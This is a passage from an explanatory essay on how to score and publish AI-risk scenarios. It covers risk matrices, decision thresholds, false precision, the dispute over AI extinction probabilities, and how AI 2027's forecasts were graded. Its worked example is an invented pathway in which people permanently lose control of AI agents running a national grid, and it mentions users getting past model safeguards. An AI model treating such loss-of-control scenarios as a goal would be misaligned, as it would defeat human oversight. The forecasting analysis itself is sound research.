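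The ministry also warns about "accident splitting". If an author divides pathway B into two versions with a probability of 15% each, both drop from the top band of the National Risk Register to the second. For this reason, Koessler and Schuett advise describing all risks at the same level of detail. Estimators who know the matrix may also adjust their answers to keep a risk out of the cells that attract scrutiny, so the analyst should collect the estimates before showing anyone the matrix's colours.

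Another defence of matrices is that nothing better is possible without data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that people praise them as the "weapon of choice" in such cases. Wall replies that an expert who places a risk in a cell has already estimated its probability and outcome, with all the usual biases, and that vague labels add further errors. He would rather have the same experts help build a quantitative model. That is good advice when someone can describe the steps of a pathway, because the experts' reasoning then stays visible. It helps less with harms that people can't easily price, such as the collapse of democracy.

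Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI developers, but they expect ultimate catastrophes to be extremely hard to rate. They suggest rating the sources of a catastrophe instead, such as users getting past a model's safeguards. If the probabilities of those sources are also too uncertain, a developer can replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how weak the existing controls are. The developer then avoids giving an unsupported probability, but the matrix no longer shows how likely the harm is.

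There is little evidence on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on this in 2008. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people, using hypothetical floods, and found that a matrix did not always convey the risks better than a short text. Labels that grew in proportion to the scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people more than labels of 1 to 5. But these experiments mainly tested whether people understood the risks, and people who understand a matrix can still be misled if its colours are wrong.

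If an organisation requires a matrix, the analyst can at least show the uncertainty. The range for the invented five-step pathway, 0.12% to 15%, stretches from the first band of the National Risk Register to the fourth. The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars instead of a single point. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes deriving warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard will be, partly so that forecasters can check the warnings afterwards.

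### Why instability should stay separate

Multiplying a pathway's probability and distance by its instability as well often counts instability twice, because the probability may already reflect it. Suppose a pathway requires a truce between AI developers to collapse within three years. If the truce has a 20% chance of ending each year, this step has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. In an otherwise identical pathway with a firmer truce, which has a 5% chance of ending each year, the probability is 14%. The first pathway is therefore 3.4 times as likely as the second because its truce is more fragile. Multiplying by the yearly rates as well would make it look almost 14 times as serious.

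The multiplication can also wrongly give a scenario less weight because it is hard to escape. With the invented exit rates of 0.5% a year for the loss of control over the grid and 5% for secret government AI programmes, the loss of control would count for a tenth as much as the secret programmes.

If the harm continues for as long as the state lasts, the analyst can use duration instead. Over fifty years, the expected time in the state is the sum of the chances of still being there at the start of each year, or (1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰) / q, where q is the yearly exit rate. This gives about 44 years for the loss of control and 18 for the secret programmes, assuming the rates stay constant and the world does not return to the state after leaving it. Multiplying these durations by the harm per year gives more weight to the bad state that lasts longer. The calculation omits whatever follows the exit,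 which could be a treaty or a war, so the profile needs a separate entry for it.

Other meanings of instability need different treatment. A disruption rating probably overlaps with the distance score, since both measure how bad the state is. Sensitivity to a shock belongs in the probability of the step where the shock occurs. There is no obvious reason to multiply a loss by an inconsistency score.

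### When a rough number is enough

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. The measure is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the loss is above 1/100, or 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss prevented. The analyst then only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

| Cost of the measure | Pays above | What a range of 0.12% to 15% implies |
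|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | The whole range favours the measure |
| 1 | 1% | The range does not settle the matter |
| 20 | 20% | The whole range is against it |

A better estimate could change the decision only in the middle row. The best guess there, 2.5%, favours the measure, so a decision-maker who trusts it can go ahead. Further research would help her only if it showed that the probability was below 1%. At the bottom of the range, skipping the measure would save her 1 unit and leave an expected loss of 0.12, for a net saving of 0.88. A study that cost more than 0.88 units would not be worth buying for this decision.

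A measure that blocks only one pathway should be compared with that pathway's probability, while a measure that would prevent the end state by any route should be compared with the outcome probability. If a measure works only half the time, the threshold doubles. The size of the loss matters just as much. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units, the threshold for a 1-unit measure could be anywhere from 10% down to 0.1%.

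Decision-makers may also judge the same loss differently. Wall illustrates this with a simulated forecast of earthquake costs over 20 years and a formula that gives losses more weight than gains. Under this formula, the risk is significant to someone who regards any cost above 20 as a loss, but not to someone who sets that threshold at 28. Both use the same forecast, so more data would not resolve their disagreement.

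Some organisations set a limit on the risk they will accept instead of comparing costs. A limit of 0.1% would settle the case above, because the whole range exceeds it. But Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 AI companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit, and that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which give no number to compare a probability with.

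### Looking for actions that work across scenarios

When the range straddles the threshold and nobody can narrow it, analysts can use robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. They use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They consider probabilities late in the process, if at all, by asking how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be the better choice.

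A small invented example shows the logic. An action's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any available action would have produced in the same future.

| Action | Loss if agents stay controllable | Loss if they become uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Keep staff who can run the grid by hand | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Keep agents off the grid | 25 | 25 | 25 |

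Keeping the staff is never far from the best action, though it is not the best in either future. It has the lowest expected loss when the probability of uncontrollable agents is between about 4% and 81%, so people who disagree widely about that probability could still agree to keep the staff.

This robustness comes with a worse average result if the best guess is right. At a probability of 2.5%, the expected loss is 2.5 for doing nothing and about 3.7 for keeping the staff. The extra loss of about 1.2 works like an insurance premium. Someone who trusts the 2.5% and cares only about the average should choose doing nothing over keeping the staff.

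The method also doesn't remove the need to judge what is plausible. If an analyst includes a far-fetched future, it has as much influence over the largest regret as a likely one. The analyst also needs a model of how each action performs in each future. Water planners can simulate rivers and reservoirs, but the losses in the table above are guesses, much like the probabilities they are meant to replace.

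The list of actions can also affect the choice. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, removing all computer control from the grid, with a loss of 60 in the first future and 1 in the second. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the second future from 25 to 1, which raises the largest regret for keeping the staff from 5 to 29. Keeping agents off the grid, whose largest regret is still 25, becomes the preferred action. Setting a limit on acceptable loss avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the limit. The group could keep the staff under a limit of 30 but not under a limit of 29.

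## Recognising false precision

The best guesses for the five steps of the invented pathway multiply to exactly 2.52%. An analyst who publishes that figure is being falsely precise, because she states the probability more exactly than her evidence and method allow. Rounding it to 2.5% or 3% fixes only the most visible part of the problem. Her range around the estimate may still be too narrow, or the event may be too vaguely defined to have a probability.

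### Digits, ranges and definitions

To find surplus digits, a reader can move each input up and down by half a unit in its last digit and see how much the result changes. The first step's probability of 0.7 could stand for anything from 0.65 to 0.75. If all five inputs are at the bottom of such ranges, the pathway probability is 1.4%, and if all are at the top, it is 4.2%. The inputs are therefore too imprecise to justify the decimals in 2.52%, and even the 2 is doubtful.

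A range that is too narrow is harder to spot, because giving any range looks modest. Readers can check by asking what the author varied to produce it. If every value came from the same formula with different inputs, the range leaves out model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the formula is right. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but in the forum discussion *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers debated which kind of average suits such estimates. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1%. If an analyst varies the forecasts but always takes the geometric mean, her range won't reflect that fivefold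 difference.

An event is too vague to have a probability if two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it has happened. Carpenter and colleagues point out that probability theory assumes analysts can describe each event and tell it apart from the others. "AGI" is often too vague in this way. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The term could refer to either. Even with the definition fixed, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

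One way to make a forecast about a vague term checkable is to name a judge. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These figures have a clear meaning because anyone can check what Bostrom has affirmed, but they are forecasts of one person's opinion.

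### What more simulation runs can fix

Running a simulation more times can add digits to a result without adding any knowledge of the world. If a share p of n independent runs completes the pathway, the typical sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so each hundredfold increase in runs adds roughly one reliable digit. For a share of 2.5%, the error is about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 runs, 0.05 with 100,000 and 0.005 with ten million.

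Running a simulation more times estimates the model's output more precisely but does not correct errors in its inputs. If the last step has a probability of 0.5 and the analyst entered 0.3, the right answer is 4.2%, but ten million runs will still give a result very close to 2.5%. The same limit applies to Ross's simulation of the German energy transition, in which 14 of 500 pathways, or 2.8%, ended with high emissions. The sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, and 50,000 runs would cut it to 0.07. The extra runs would not determine how fast the uncertainty about the matrix should grow, which may matter much more.

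### When precision is worth having

Rounding can also discard real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The tournament's 380 questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

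Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the scores. With three equal bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score per question.

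| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins, like the phrase "we judge that" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| 3 bins, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 7 unequal bins recommended to US intelligence analysts | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were low. If one of them gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding to two bins changes the 1% to 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, 625 times as high but still small. The median increases for superforecasters were 142% with two bins and 1.7% with the recommended seven.

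Friedman and colleagues stress the accuracy lost to rounding, and the case against using only two or three bins is very strong. The table also shows that seven well-chosen categories preserved nearly all of most forecasters' accuracy. On the average question, rounding stopped doing measurable harm at about six bins, though the average superforecaster needed eleven. Working in a team and an hour of probability training each increased the number of bins forecasters could use, whereas education and numeracy made little difference.

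Precision helped less at the ends of the scale. When forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% were replaced with the midpoint of their bin, the median score for all forecasters improved slightly, although the average got worse. Superforecasters lost accuracy on both measures. Most people may therefore have little skill at telling 2% from 7%, and the probability of a long pathway usually falls at this low end of the scale.

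<br>

The study covers forecasts made an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that it cannot show whether precision helps in forecasts made several years ahead. Every question also needed an answer that judges could record, so participants could learn from their mistakes. Nobody estimating the last step of the invented pathway will get such feedback before 2036. The study's 380 questions are also too few to show whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", even though coarse categories made geopolitical forecasts worse. The evidence for using percentages for the early, checkable steps of a pathway is much stronger than the evidence for giving an exact figure for the whole.

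### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities raise a further problem, because the calculation behind them may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report on a catastrophe X gives only the probability of X if the report's argument is sound. Writing A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed", they calculate the full probability as

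P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million, but a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate of the risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 (if the argument is sound) plus 0.01 × 0.01 (if it is flawed), or about one in ten thousand. That is about a hundred times the reported figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

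A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. They distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
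- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- The calculation may contain a slip. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use put the error rate at about 88%.

"Probing the Improbable" uses the safety of particle accelerators as its main test case. One analysis put the risk that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the safety argument overlooked the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived. The estimated risk was still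 very low after their correction.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large. A probability far smaller than the error rate of similar arguments is therefore a sign that the author has left out model uncertainty.

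One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so is safe. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. A second, independent argument can lower the estimated risk. If two arguments each support a figure of one in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is also 1%, the total risk drops to about two in a million.

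AI pathways seldom have such tiny probabilities, and a 1% chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 2.5%. But the chance of a flaw is probably much higher for AI than for particle physics. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that her general picture of how AI developers behave is adequate, an 80% chance that, if so, the five steps are an adequate model, and a 99% chance that the arithmetic is right. Multiplying these gives a 71% chance that the estimate is sound and a 29% chance of a flaw. If the pathway's probability given a flaw is 10%, the total is 0.71 × 2.5% + 0.29 × 10%, or 4.7%. If it is 0.5%, the total is 1.9%. Model uncertainty nearly always raises a one-in-a-million estimate, but it can move an estimate of a few per cent in either direction.

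### The dispute over AI extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not just to drop the surplus digits. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's number has no authority without a justification. They examine three possible kinds of justification.

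A probability can be based on past frequency, which insurers use to price car insurance. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A trusted model could replace past cases. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they can use thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls with size, then extend the pattern to large impacts. No comparable model exists for technology and politics.

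Estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement, and those judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill with rare events, so it would not show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under a logarithmic score, which punishes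 confident mistakes more heavily. These figures are so high partly because luck affects the two sets of questions differently. The conclusion still holds if both forecasters answer the same questions, because roughly 100,000 would be needed under either score, far more than any forecaster is likely to answer.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or forecast its effects. They would accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

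A reader's comment below the essay points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the same unprecedented event. The reader adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle, and others would place the burden on those who create a danger.

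*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that doing nothing is also a choice, so governments have to work with contested expert estimates whenever they cannot postpone a decision. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the related argument that every event is unique in some way and that its probability depends on which events it is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI far more unique than elections or wars.

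Another reader adds support for their case by comparing AI with asteroids. An asteroid's course does not depend on people, so astronomers can estimate what the risk would be if nobody intervened. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A probability of extinction from AI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which precautions she assumes.

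The objection applies more strongly to some steps of a pathway than to others. The first four steps of the invented pathway are milestones that outsiders could check, at least eventually, and their joint probability is 8.4%. The last step, where people permanently lose control, is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate. An analyst can publish the estimate for the last step separately, so that a reader who rejects it can still use the estimate for the first four.

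### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

AI progress surprised the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave the AI results below an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them an average of 24.6%.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
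| The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models raised all four scores together, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities given to the four results yields a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

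The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a good forecasting record does not show whose extinction estimate is right.

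Forecasts for 2025 were better in some respects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's answers to a survey run by AI Digest. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
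| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test results well but were much worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Another question, about the risk from AI persuasion, could not be answered because OpenAI dropped the category. The median forecaster had given it a 40% chance, but a more careful estimate would not have made the question answerable.

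Comparing these forecasts with the 2022 tournament is not a fair test of whether forecasting has improved, because the later forecasts came from different people looking only one year ahead. But the largest errors in forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue for 2025 were still underestimates, and by spring 2026 the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact. An analyst should therefore widen her range for AI capabilities, particularly upwards, but she can't infer from this record how to adjust her range for the harm those capabilities will do.

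### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, for example to "about 1 in 40" | Surplus digits | Loses information when the forecaster can make finer distinctions |
| A range | Uncertain inputs | May be too wide to settle a decision |
| A set of probabilities | Rival models or experts | Needs an extra rule for making decisions |
| A sensitivity table | Doubtful assumptions | Covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of |
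| No number | Events that nobody can define | Leaves readers to guess, and nobody can check the guess |

Rounding is the easiest remedy for false precision, but the analyst should round only after the last multiplication so that rounding errors do not build up. She should also collect the estimates as percentages and convert only the result to odds, because asking people for odds can change their answers.

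A set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, keeps several complete judgements without weighting them by how likely each is to be right. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 to the last two steps of the pathway, and another assigns 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying each expert's figures gives 12% and 15%. If the analyst records only a range for each step, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, the product could be anywhere from 6% to 30%, though neither expert's estimate is close to those extremes. The set avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together.

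A set of probabilities can be difficult to act on. Suppose three models give a pathway probabilities of 0.5%, 2.5% and 6.3%, and a precaution is justified above 1%. Two of the estimates are above that threshold and one is below it. The analyst could follow the most pessimistic model, but then one alarming model would always determine the decision. She could instead weight the models at 20%, 60% and 20%, which gives 2.9% and supports the precaution, but this turns the set back into a single number. Also, if the set is so wide that it includes every probability between 0 and 1, ordinary evidence will never narrow it.

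A sensitivity table shows which assumption matters most. The invented pathway has a probability of 2.5% as first calculated, 4.2% if the estimators' errors are fully shared, and 6.3% if an estimator judges the third and fourth steps together at 0.5. The third and fourth steps therefore deserve more work. The table should also mark the probabilities at which the decision would change. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quotes in his newsletter recommends settling those thresholds first, because a probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions.

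Authors are right not to give a number when nobody can say what would count as the event. When the event is well defined, however, using words instead of a number can hide a judgement the author has already made. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in their written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

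## Publishing a scored scenario and checking it later

President Kennedy misread "a fair chance of success" partly because he wasn't given the 30% estimate behind it. Publishing "2.5%" alone would also mislead, because readers would have to guess which event it refers to, by when, and on what assumptions. An analyst who publishes a score should print six things beside it: the event, the time horizon, any condition, who judged it, the range, and what would change the score. The table lists these for the invented pathway's probability and for the yearly chance that the world leaves the pathway's end state. The new details are also invented.

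| Entry | Pathway probability: 2.5%, or about 1 in 40 | Exit rate: 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Event | All five steps happen, each by its own deadline and as defined in the published list | The people legally in charge can again stop the agents that run the grid and the payment system |
| Horizon | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 | Each year from 2037 to 2046 |
| Condition | None: the estimators allowed for new laws and pauses in AI development | The country is still in the end state when the year begins |
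| Who judged it | Five specialists, one for each step, in autumn 2026 | Two of the same specialists |
| Range | 0.12% to 15%, with all five estimates low or all high; leaves out doubt about the choice of steps | 0.1% to 2%, the limits that both specialists accept |
| What would change it | The result of step 1 at the end of 2028, or a law that makes operators keep staff who can run the grid by hand | A country that loses control of its agents and then restarts its grid without them |

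The outcome probability, 6% in this example, needs its own column, or readers will mistake 2.5% for the chance that people lose control by any route. Anyone publishing a distance score also needs to name the group whose desired state it uses and give the dimensions, weights and formula.

The last row lists the news that should prompt readers to reconsider the number. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to set such triggers in advance and tie them to things anyone can observe. Their examples are AI systems finishing multi-week software projects on their own and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Either development would force planners to revise scenarios that assume slow progress.

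### Words, numbers or both

The IPCC defines its probability terms numerically. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In an experiment that the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and wrote down the probability they thought each term conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the definitions.

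In 2014 the team reported a larger study, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. It compared the usual wording with a version that printed the numerical range next to each word. The drift towards 50% appeared across the samples. Printing the ranges brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish the terms better.

These studies measured what readers understood, and better understanding may not lead to better decisions, but they give a good reason to print a number in the sentence instead of in a key at the back. A range that only defines the phrase is too coarse for a pathway, because "very unlikely (0–10%)" fits both 0.1% and 9%. The analyst should write "very unlikely (about 2.5%)" and give her own range.

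### AI 2027 as story and forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, shows how hard it is to separate a story's dates from its authors' forecasts. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research and develops superhuman AI during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy, but they also called the story "one of many possible futures". They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They added a second ending because they wanted to depict a more hopeful one, so having two endings does not mean that each is 50% likely.

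Lifland, one of the team, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they accepted a less likely story to make it more detailed. He says the story's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the dates would have been a nuisance. The other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

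A story can place events earlier than its authors' median forecasts even if they choose the most likely outcome at every step. Suppose a project has three stages, and each takes one year with probability 0.5, two years with probability 0.3 and five years with probability 0.2. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each stage finishes the project in three years. The chance that all three stages take one year is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the median total is six years, because a stage can take much longer than one year but can't take less.

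Many readers took 2027 as the team's central forecast, understandably, since the year is in the title. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a separate post subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". A line under the title with each author's median and range would have prevented much of the confusion. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the predictions far off and registered opposing ones for the end of 2027, including that AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. The disagreement can therefore be partly checked, although someone would have to define "meaningful".

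### The timeline model and its critics

The scenario's dates drew on a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of its methods used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months.

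titotal, who later found the error in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of the model in June 2025. One objection was that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of what AI can do today. With the same five-month doubling, systems that manage one second of work and systems that manage one hour would both reach tasks of any length after 50 months. titotal also found that a graph the team had circulated did not match the model. The team's argument for the bent curve was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. That is plausible, but there was little data to show how sharply the curve should bend.

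The team accepted that the graph was wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that actual time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without programmers. The original model put the arrival of superhuman coders in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

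The August update added two methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace programmers. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

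All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at results from a simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the team compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

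| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leading company and its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top American companies |

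The overall pace was about 65%, but this figure depends on how the team grouped the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

One of the lowest grades, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI software research. In April 2025 the team set the starting figure too high, because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was early that year, so AI's contribution had barely grown compared with the old starting estimate. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a team member explained that the grade mostly came from the revised starting level and was a poor measure of the rate of growth.

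The story's fastest progress, from automated coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027. That year begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the story's pace, the same events would begin about 32 months after publication and end after about 51 months, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team shifted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

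The team also graded the story's wording and found most of it on pace, but authors are not the best judges of their own vague sentences. In the story, companies update their models "frequently", and one reader gave that prediction only a B or B minus because nobody had defined the word. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the more serious point that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it really has the aims its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

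In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of real-world progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the rise may come from the team dropping benchmark and computing forecasts whose dates had passed. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The team saw no sign of this and recorded it as a clear miss. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

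### The forecasts of November 2026

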